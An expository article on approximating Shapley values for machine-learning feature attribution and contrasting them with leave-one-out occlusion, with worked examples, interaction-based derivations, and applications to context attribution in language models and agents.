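# Approximating Shapley values for feature attribution, and how they compare with occlusion

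## Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution explains one output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, which is that feature's contribution to the output. Many authors call these numbers relevances. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A simple classifier puts this passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. In the attribution, the increase comes only from the passenger being female. Travelling in third class lowers the predicted chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

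The Shapley value is among the best-known rules for computing such numbers. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can gain by acting together. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible set of the other features. The number of such sets doubles with each additional feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical and practitioners use approximations. Whether an approximation is close to the exact Shapley value is a separate question from whether the exact value matches the model's behaviour when features are absent, though the two are easy to confuse.

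### The value function

Suppose a model *f* takes an input *x* with *N* features and returns a number. If the model has several outputs, such as a classifier's score for each class, the user first picks one. It need not be the highest score, since a user may want to know whether the input holds evidence for or against another class, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. The features can be almost anything. In their experiments, they are voice measurements, positions in a DNA sequence and the pixels of an image.

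Measuring a feature's contribution requires comparing the model's output with and without that feature, but most models cannot run with part of the input missing. The usual solution is to replace the absent feature with a substitute value, called a baseline. Ancona and colleagues use zero. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists alternatives such as the population average or, for images, a blurred copy. The choice of baseline affects the attributions, and some methods average over many replacement values instead of fixing one.

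A coalition *S* is a set of features that keep their actual values while the baseline replaces all the others. The value function *v* assigns a number to each coalition. With a fixed baseline that number is the model's output on the partly replaced input, which we can write *x_S*, minus its output on the baseline alone:

$$v(S) = f(x_S) - f(x_\varnothing)$$

The subtraction gives the empty coalition a value of zero, as game theory requires, and doesn't change the differences between coalitions' values. Computing each value takes one forward run of the model, called a network evaluation. Researchers usually measure the computation an attribution method needs in network evaluations, because running times depend on the implementation.

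The marginal contribution of feature *i* to a coalition *S* that does not contain it is *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), the change in value when *i* joins *S*. This contribution generally differs between coalitions, and the Shapley value of *i* is a particular average of it across them.

### The formula over coalitions and over orderings

Writing *F* for the set of all *N* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

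$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction looks arbitrary until one imagines the features arriving one at a time, in random order, with every order equally likely. There are *N*! orders in all. In how many of them do exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*? The members of *S* can line up in |*S*|! ways, and the features that come after *i* can line up in (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! ways. The fraction is therefore the probability that *i*, on arrival, finds precisely the coalition *S* in place. Grouping the terms by order instead of by coalition gives an equivalent formula:

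$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all orders π, and *P* is the set of features that precede *i* in π. The Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of the features.

A third reading is useful for hand calculation. In a random order, feature *i* is equally likely to be in any position, so each coalition size from 0 to *N* − 1 has the same total weight, 1/*N*, shared equally among the coalitions of that size. Averaging the marginal contributions within each size, and then averaging over the sizes, gives the Shapley value. There are few very small or very large coalitions, so each one has more weight than a medium-sized coalition.

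### A neuron with four features

For example, an artificial neuron might receive contributions of 2, 1, 1 and −2 from four features, A, B, C and D. The baseline is zero, so an absent feature contributes nothing. The neuron's output for a coalition is max(0, sum of the contributions present), and its baseline output is 0. The four features form sixteen coalitions.

| Coalition | Sum of contributions | Output *v*(*S*) |
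|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | −2 | 0 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 |
| A, C | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 2 | 2 |
| B, D | −1 | 0 |
| C, D | −1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 |

Feature A raises the output from 0 to 2 when it joins the empty coalition. When it joins a single feature, it adds 2 if that feature is B or C and nothing if it is D, because A and D cancel, so the average is 4/3. When it joins two features, it adds 2 to the pair B and C but only 1 to a pair that includes D, and the average is again 4/3. When it joins all three others, it adds 2. A's Shapley value is the average over these four coalition sizes, (2 + 4/3 + 4/3 + 2)/4 = 5/3. The other features' values are calculated the same way.

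| Feature | Joins none | Joins one | Joins two | Joins three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 5/3 |
| B | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| C | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| D | 0 | −4/3 | −2 | −2 | −4/3 |

The four values add up to 2, the neuron's output on the full input, but none of them equals its feature's contribution to the neuron's sum. D contributes −2 to the sum, but its Shapley value is −4/3 because the neuron cannot output less than zero, so adding D first leaves the output unchanged. The other features' values are smaller than their contributions to the sum, since part of what they add may only offset D without raising the output.

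Without the cut-off at zero, the model would be linear, each feature's marginal contribution would be the same in every order, and averaging would change nothing. With the cut-off, the contributions depend heavily on the order. If the features arrive as A, B, C, D, their marginal contributions are 2, 1, 1 and −2. If they arrive as D, B, A, C, then D and B add nothing, and A and C add 1 each. The contributions sum to 2 in both cases, and nothing in the neuron favours one order over the other.

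### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The argument for averaging over all orders, rather than in some other way, is based on four axioms, or conditions that an attribution should meet.

- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Null player: a feature that changes nothing, whichever coalition it joins, receives zero. D is not a null player in the example, although it has no effect on its own.
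- Symmetry: two features receive the same amount if swapping one for the other never changes the value of a coalition. B and C are such a pair.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, with completeness and the null-player condition combined into one. He proved that only one rule for turning value functions into attributions satisfies all the axioms, and that rule is the formula above. The user's choice of value function therefore determines the attributions.

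Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which also gives another way to compute the values. It starts with the simplest value functions, which equal 1 when every feature in a chosen set *T* is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside *T* never change the value, so by the null-player axiom they receive zero. The members of *T* are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts, and completeness fixes the amount at 1/|*T*|. Every value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones in exactly one way, so linearity determines its attributions.

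The weight on a set *T* in this sum is the interaction of *T*, also known as its Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in *T* is present. For a set with one member, it is that feature's effect on its own. Štrumbelj and Kononenko arrived at the Shapley value by dividing each interaction equally among its features, since the interaction would not exist if any of them were missing. They then proved that the result matches Shapley's formula.

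In the neuron, A, B and C have individual effects of 2, 1 and 1, and D has none. The pairs A–D, B–D and C–D have interactions of −2, −1 and −1, because D cancels the other feature's effect when only the two are present. The sets A–B–D and A–C–D each have an interaction of +1, because the pair interactions in each set add up to −3 but D lowers the output by only 2. All remaining interactions are zero. D's share is −2/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = −4/3, as before.

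If any one of the axioms is dropped, other rules satisfy the rest. Crediting features by the fixed order D, B, A, C satisfies every axiom except symmetry, since B receives 0 and C receives 1 although they play identical roles. The Banzhaf value, another index from cooperative game theory, weights all coalitions equally. It gives the neuron's features 3/2, 3/4, 3/4 and −3/2, which add up to 1.5 instead of the 2 that completeness requires. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that breaks only linearity. It gives zero to null players and divides the total equally among the other players. On the neuron, each feature would receive 1/2, including D, which never raises the output. Dividing the total equally among all features, including null players, satisfies every axiom except the null-player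 condition.

### Whether the axioms are the right demands

The theorem establishes which rule satisfies the axioms, but not whether an explanation of a model should satisfy them. Linearity has drawn the most suspicion. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. The sum of two games between people has no obvious meaning. The axiom is somewhat easier to justify for models, because networks and ensembles do add up the outputs of their parts, and Ancona and colleagues defend it by arguing that such sums need to be preserved.

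Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the Shapley value is unique even when the axioms apply only to the games built by adding and subtracting subgames of a single value function. A subgame is the same game with only some of the players taking part. This answers the complaint that the theorem depends on comparisons with unrelated models, but uniqueness still requires linearity, or some substitute, within that smaller family.

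Kumar and colleagues also give a case where they find the Shapley values uninformative. The model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with a mean of zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so the Shapley value divides the output equally among the features, even if one has a far larger magnitude than the rest. This equal division is reasonable if the attribution is meant to show how much the output depends on each feature's presence, since losing any one feature makes the expected output zero. It does not show which change in the data would move the output most.

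Completeness also has critics. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue in *Feature Importance* (2023) that there is no clear reason why importance should add up, especially when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. They are concerned with the importance of variables in statistical models, where the unit can be unclear. When a Shapley value explains a single output, it has the same unit as that output, but it is still hard to interpret. A's value in the example is 5/3, a weighted average of its marginal contributions across coalitions, but its contribution to any one coalition is 0, 1 or 2.

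Even symmetry and the null-player condition are open to objection. If one feature causes another, a user may want to credit the cause ahead of its effect. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others (2019) that does this by averaging only over orders in which causes precede effects. The null-player axiom applies to the value function and not directly to the model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the objection that, under one common value function for predictive power, a feature receives zero only if it is independent of the target and of all other features, so irrelevant features may receive credit. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a more general criticism. It disputes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that, under the axioms, any effect of a feature on the output will show in its contribution, and argues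 that the size of a Shapley value need not reflect the feature's importance.

### From cooperative games to model explanations

Statisticians used the Shapley value well before machine learning researchers did. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 used it to divide the variance that a linear regression explains among its predictors. That work concerned a model's fit to a whole dataset, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. They were dissatisfied with general explanation methods that masked one feature at a time, because these could fail when features were redundant. Their 2009 version retrained the classifier on every subset of features. Their 2010 version kept the trained classifier, averaged its predictions over possible values of the absent features, and used sampling to avoid going through every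 subset.

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, extended this work and connected it with several explanation methods that had developed separately. The following year came the paper that made the approach popular. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, one that predicts the output by adding up the attributions of the features present:

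$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i z_i$$

where *z_i* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output with no features present. Six existing methods turned out to have this form. Lundberg and Lee then stated a uniqueness theorem with different axioms, which they drew from work by Young (1985). Local accuracy is completeness under another name. Missingness gives zero to features already absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same in every coalition, its attribution must not fall.

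Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry follows from consistency and so need not be a separate axiom. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, disproves this with a rule that adds features in a fixed order and credits each with the value it adds. Suppose two features have a value of 1 each on their own and 3 together. They are interchangeable, yet the rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, while meeting all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Van Batenburg also shows that their printed formula violates local accuracy in a case with a missing feature. The thesis proves that the Shapley value is unique once symmetry is restored as an axiom and the conditions refer only to features present in the input, so neither finding undermines the value itself.

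### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and a network with *N* features has 2 to the power *N* of them. The four-feature neuron required 16. The same coalition values can be used to calculate the Shapley value of every feature. One of Ancona and colleagues' experiments uses a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, and a single explanation there takes 262,144 network evaluations. They did this for 100 test cases, which took about 26 million evaluations. Going through the orders one by one would take far longer, since 18 features have about 6.4 quadrillion of them. For a small image of 784 pixels, the number of coalitions has 237 digits.

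Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for computing Shapley values exactly at 20 to 25 features. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of features, although some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For most networks, users therefore have only an estimate of the Shapley value.

Estimation error is the distance between an approximate Shapley value and the exact one. Fidelity is how closely the output implied by an explanation matches the model's actual output when features are removed. The values in the neuron example have no estimation error, but for the coalition of A and D they imply an output of 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3, while the neuron outputs 0.

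## Removing one feature at a time, compared with Shapley values

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it from the full input and see how much the output changes. This method is called leave-one-out occlusion. With a fixed baseline, the score of feature *i* is

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x_{F \setminus \{i\}}) = v(F) - v(F \setminus \{i\})$$

A positive score means the output falls when the feature is removed. Scoring all *N* features takes *N* + 1 network evaluations, one for the full input and one for each removal. For the Parkinson's network with 18 features, that is 19 evaluations, compared with 262,144 for exact Shapley values. In the four-feature neuron, removing A lowers the output from 2 to 0, removing either B or C lowers it to 1, and removing D raises it to 4. The occlusion scores are therefore 2, 1, 1 and −2.

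### Grey squares and sampled patches

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier at each position and mapped the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the network's fifth layer came from text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest internal response did not show what the output depended on most.

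Each feature in this experiment is a square of pixels, because hiding a single pixel usually changes the output little. The method requires one evaluation per position of the square, plus one for the intact image. The experimenter chooses the size of the square, and Ancona and colleagues warn that such choices can heavily affect the explanation. Passing a square's score on to its pixels causes another problem. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that each pixel then receives credit for the effects of all its neighbours in the square, including interactions in which it takes no part.

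A grey square is also only one possible baseline. Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, averages the prediction over many replacement values instead:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{a} p(x_i = a \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, x_i = a)$$

Here *c* is the class and *x* with the subscript \\*i* is the input without feature *i*. The first factor is the probability of each replacement value, given the rest of the input. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified it by treating the features as independent. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) considered this too crude for images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, they sampled each patch from a distribution that depends on the pixels around it. A patch then scores highly only if it matters to the class and cannot be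 predicted from its surroundings. In their examples, the resulting maps concentrated more closely on the object.

They measured the change in odds rather than in probability:

$$\text{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

The choice between probabilities and log odds matters when the model is nearly certain. If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the occlusion score is 0.009 in probabilities, but the odds fall about tenfold, which gives a score of about 3.3 in base-2 log odds. Probabilities also depend on the competing classes. A drop can mean weaker evidence for one class or stronger evidence for another, so Zintgraf and colleagues got different maps from the probabilities than from the layer just before them. For an image of an elephant, the three leading classes were all kinds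 of elephant and had similar evidence in that earlier layer, whereas the probabilities depended on the ears.

Occlusion loses much of its speed when it averages over replacements. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image and drew 10 samples at each position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 such positions and so needs about 460,000 evaluations. On a graphics processor, their method took an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three image classifiers of the period.

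### One coalition out of many

The Shapley formula gives the coalition of all the other features a weight of 1/*N*. Occlusion gives this coalition a weight of 1 and leaves out the rest. With 18 features, occlusion uses only one of the 131,072 marginal contributions that each Shapley value averages. The occlusion score is what a feature adds when it comes last in a random order, which is why the neuron's occlusion scores match the column in the earlier table for features that join three others.

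Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, describe each removal-based attribution method by three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results. When occlusion and the Shapley value are applied to the same output with the same baseline, they differ only in the third choice, and any difference between their scores is due entirely to how they treat interactions between features.

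Write *I*(*T*) for the interaction of a set *T*. The value of a coalition is the sum of the interactions of all the sets inside it:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

Removing feature *i* from the full input eliminates the interaction of every set that contains *i* and leaves the others as they were. Subtracting the two sums gives

$$o_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F} I(T) - \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} I(T) = \sum_{T \ni i} I(T)$$

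For the Shapley value, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's equal division follows from letting the features arrive in random order. The interaction of *T* appears at the moment when the last member of *T* arrives, and that member's marginal contribution includes all of it. Each member is equally likely to be the last, so feature *i* collects *I*(*T*) with probability 1/|*T*|. Averaging over the orders gives

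$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Both formulas contain the same interactions, but occlusion gives each member of a set the whole interaction of that set, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the members. For D in the neuron, the full interactions add up to the occlusion score of −2, and the equal shares add up to the Shapley value of −4/3.

Deng and colleagues derived the same two results by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline and grouping the terms by the features that appear in them. They proved that the terms for a given set add up to its Harsanyi dividend, and wrote fourteen attribution methods as different ways of distributing these terms among the features. A Taylor series requires a smooth function, so they replaced the sharp cut-off at zero in common networks with a smooth approximation. The argument from random orders doesn't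 require smoothness, since it uses only the values of the coalitions.

Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room from three objects, each either present or absent:

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

With all three present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, for a total of 9. The Shapley value gives 3⅔ to the book and ⅔ each to the other two, for a total of 5. Deng and colleagues treat the excess as a flaw in occlusion, because one of their three principles for faithful attribution requires the shares of an interaction to add up to that interaction. This principle applies completeness to each interaction separately, so anyone who doubts that importance should add up has reason to doubt it too.

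### Two features joined by OR and by AND

The difference is easiest to see in a model that has two features and outputs 1 or 0. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, and an AND model outputs 1 only if both are. Both features are present in the input, and the baseline output is 0.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with feature 1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with feature 2 alone | 1 | 0 |
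| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Own effect of each feature | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | 1 |
| Occlusion scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Under OR, each feature has an effect of 1 on its own, but the output with both is only 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Each occlusion score adds the whole interaction to the feature's own effect, giving 1 − 1 = 0, and each Shapley value adds half of it, giving 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Under AND, neither feature has an effect on its own and the interaction is 1, so each occlusion score is 1 and each Shapley value is 1/2.

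With *n* features under AND, only the full set has a nonzero interaction, which equals 1. Every occlusion score is 1, so the scores add up to *n*, while every Shapley value is 1/*n*. With *n* features under OR, the interaction of a set is +1 if the set has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. For two or more features, half of the sets that contain a given feature are odd and half are even, so their interactions cancel and every occlusion score is 0. The Shapley values are again 1/*n*, since the features are interchangeable and their values must add up to the output of 1.

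If a model outputs 1 when at least *k* of its *n* features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value is 1/*n* whatever *k* is, but its occlusion score is 0 unless *k* equals *n*. For example, if the model needs nine of its ten features, every occlusion score is 0, even though removing any two features would change the output to 0.

Occlusion gives two features scores of 0 and 0 when the model joins them by OR, and also when the model uses neither. Shapley values distinguish these cases, but they give each feature 1/2 whether the model joins the two by OR or by AND. They therefore don't show whether the output would stay the same if one feature were removed, as it would with OR but not with AND.

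### Saturation and double counting

The zeros under OR are an extreme case of saturation. An output is saturated when the features' combined contributions exceed its limit, so removing one feature changes it little. In a milder case, two features contribute 0.8 each to an output that cannot exceed 1. Removing either lowers the output by only 0.2, while each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Redundant inputs, such as two sensors that measure the same quantity, can produce this pattern in practice.

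The result for AND is double counting. Each feature receives credit for an effect that requires the other as well, so the scores add up to more than there is to explain. Summed over all features, the occlusion scores differ from the total that completeness demands by

$$\sum_i o_i - v(F) = \sum_{|T| \ge 2} (|T| - 1)\, I(T)$$

Computing this gap takes only one extra evaluation, the output on the baseline. A large gap proves that the model has interactions, but a gap of zero doesn't prove that it has none, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. In the neuron, pair interactions add −4 to the gap and three-way interactions add +4, so the occlusion scores add up to 2, the correct total.

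Occlusion is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value only if the model has no interactions or its interactions offset one another. Sarpong and Commey, who call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", describe it as unbiased when the occluded features are independent of the others, but independence is not enough. If the two features under OR came from separate coin tosses, occlusion with a fixed baseline would still give 0 where the Shapley value is 1/2.

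One correction is to average the effect of removing a feature from the full input with the effect of adding it to the empty coalition. The first effect includes all of the feature's interactions and the second includes none, so their mean includes half of each interaction, which is the correct share for a pair. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, this mean equals the Shapley value, and computing it for all *N* features takes only 2*N* + 2 evaluations. If the model does have such interactions, the mean can differ from the Shapley value. For A in the neuron, both effects are 2, but the Shapley value is 5/3.

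### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and three methods that work backwards through the network all give exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline. The first of the three, gradient times input, multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The second, Integrated Gradients, instead uses the average of that slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The third, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer.

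The reason is short. A linear model has the form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In a linear model with a baseline of zero, as in the neuron without its cut-off, feature *i* adds *w_i x_i* whatever order the features are added in, so its occlusion score equals its Shapley value. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also return *w_i x_i*, because the slope is *w_i* at every point. DeepLIFT returns the same product, since the model has no non-linear step where its rules could matter. The baseline has to be zero for gradient times input to match the Shapley value. If feature *i* had a baseline of *b_i*, its Shapley value would be *w_i*(*x_i* − *b_i*), but gradient times input would still return *w_i x_i*.

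Occlusion scores equal Shapley values even for a nonlinear model if it adds up a separate curve for each feature, because such a model has no interactions. Gradient times input fails on this kind of model because the slope of a curve at the input does not determine how far the curve has risen from the baseline.

When features interact, the methods give different answers even for a simple function. One example is *f* = *x*₁²*x*₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so removing features has the same effect as in the AND model.

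| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness here but gives the first feature twice as much attribution as the second, because it divides each Taylor term in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value uses only the outputs with features fully present or fully absent, where the exponent makes no difference. DeepLIFT has no single entry in the table because its scores can differ between networks whose layers compute the same function in different ways.

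### Which question each score answers

An occlusion score measures how much the output would change if one feature were removed and the rest kept. A Shapley value is a feature's fair share, as defined by Shapley's axioms, of the difference between the full output and the baseline output. If a clinic wants to know how much a prediction depends on one test result, occlusion measures this exactly with two network evaluations. The Shapley value would also include the result's effect when most other results are absent, a situation the clinic may never face.

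Occlusion also keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones, because it replaces only one feature at a time. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, so on average about half of the other features are at their baselines, and the model may never have seen anything similar in training. Occlusion is the better choice when the question is about removing a single feature, when each model evaluation takes a lot of computation, or when heavily altered inputs would produce meaningless outputs. It is a poor choice when features duplicate one another or when the scores have to sum to the total change in the model's output.

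Adding up features' occlusion scores or Shapley values doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing several features at once. Removing A and B lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0. Their occlusion scores add up to 3 and their Shapley values to 2.5, so both sums overstate the drop. Sensitivity-n experiments measure such mismatches on real networks. Subset erasure avoids adding up scores by searching directly for a small set of features that preserves the output.

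### Leave-one-out scores for language models

Language models have given occlusion a new use. A user often supplies documents along with a question, and may want to know which passages the answer depended on. Researchers call this context attribution. The features are sentences, paragraphs or documents, and removing one usually means deleting its text, so no baseline value is necessary. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take as the output the log-probability of the response *R* that the model originally gave to the question *Q* with the context *C*:

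$$o_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

With natural logarithms, a score of about 0.69 means that deleting passage *s_i* halves the probability of the response. Scoring a context of 100 sentences takes 101 forward passes, far fewer than exact Shapley values need, but this can still require much more compute than generating the response did.

Liu and colleagues combined several ways of cutting that cost:

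- Stored activations. The model's internal results for the text before the deleted passage do not change, so a program can reuse them. This saves about half of the arithmetic in theory and made the computation 1.6 times as fast in practice, with almost no change in the scores.
- Removal in groups. The program first deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores and examines single sentences only within them.
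- Smaller models. A small model from the same family scores the large model's response in its place, or picks out the passages that the large model should examine.

The main target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several paragraphs, the target's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Of the target's unusually influential sentences, 85% were also among the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten. Together, the techniques made attribution more than 300 times as fast, and at times about 30 times as fast as generating the response.

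Removing groups assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. Based on the interaction formulas, the correlation would probably be weaker if sentences in the same paragraph often duplicated or depended on one another. But a few passages with very large effects can dominate a correlation. The test also covered only sentences within one paragraph, so it doesn't show how often two separate paragraphs contain the same answer, which is the OR case that occlusion handles worst.

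Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well a method ranked the passages with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. By that measure, their techniques matched ContextCite with orders of magnitude less computation. ContextCite fits a linear model to the response's probability under many different deletions, so its weights reflect combinations of removals that occlusion doesn't test. Some of its disagreement with leave-one-out scores may therefore reflect a difference in what it measures rather than an error.

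The speed-ups in *AttriBoT* have no accuracy guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, under an assumption about the model. They fade out a token (a word or part of a word) instead of deleting it, by lowering its weight in the model's attention layers from full strength to zero. This makes the output a smooth function of the fading weights, which they expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every token. For the higher orders, they fade tokens in random combinations, estimate each token's terms from the results, and compute the score exactly for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

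The assumption, which they call stability, is that the terms of the series shrink quickly as their order rises. If it holds, then with 99% probability every score has an error of at most a constant times ε after a number of evaluations proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This number does not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. However, each evaluation takes more compute than a plain forward run because it tracks gradients and several orders of derivatives. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

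Their experiment is small, and they describe it as a proof of concept. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered a question from 12 short passages, one of which held the answer. They computed that passage's score exactly, kept the passage in the prompt and estimated the scores of the other 11. The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the four orders they examined, as stability requires, but this check did not cover removing the passage that mattered most. They also note that with 12 passages direct computation may be faster.

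*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) builds on the leave-one-out scores themselves, using them to separate the context's contribution to a response from that of the model's training. The method sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of their total and compares each share with an equal split among the passages. A passage with at least an equal share counts as support from the context, and the method attributes the rest mainly to the model's prior knowledge. Because of saturation, deleting either of two passages that state the same fact may barely affect the response, and the method could then attribute that fact to prior knowledge even though it appears twice in the prompt.

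*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out attribution to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. The method deletes one earlier component of the agent's record at a time and measures the change in a later action's average log-probability per token, which makes long and short actions comparable. The paper compares this with incremental attribution, which scores each component by the change when it first enters the record. Incremental attribution uses only one of the orderings that the Shapley value averages over, the order in which events happened. If an agent reads the same instruction in two messages and either would have been enough to produce the action, incremental attribution credits the first message, leave-one-out credits neither, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally.

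## Which Shapley value is meant, and when it can be computed exactly

We can judge an approximation's accuracy only if we know which exact value it approximates. That value depends on the model, the input, and how the value function fills in absent features. The examples so far used a fixed baseline, but the most widely used estimators average over many replacement values, and there are two ways to choose them. Two programs can therefore return different Shapley values for the same prediction even if neither has any estimation error.

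### Three value functions

In the formulas below, the subscript *S* marks the features in the coalition and the barred subscript marks the absent ones. The formulas leave out the subtraction that sets the empty coalition's value to zero.

The baseline value function takes the absent features from one fixed input *b*:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

The marginal value function takes them from a random row *Z* of a dataset, known as the background data, and averages the outputs:

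$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages only over inputs that agree with *x* on the features in the coalition:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Many authors call the marginal version interventional because it sets the coalition's features to their actual values, regardless of what the rest of the background row contains.

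A marginal value function is the average of baseline value functions, one for each background row. By linearity, the marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values over those rows, so the choice of background data affects the result, as the choice of a baseline does. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature never changes, so its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1.

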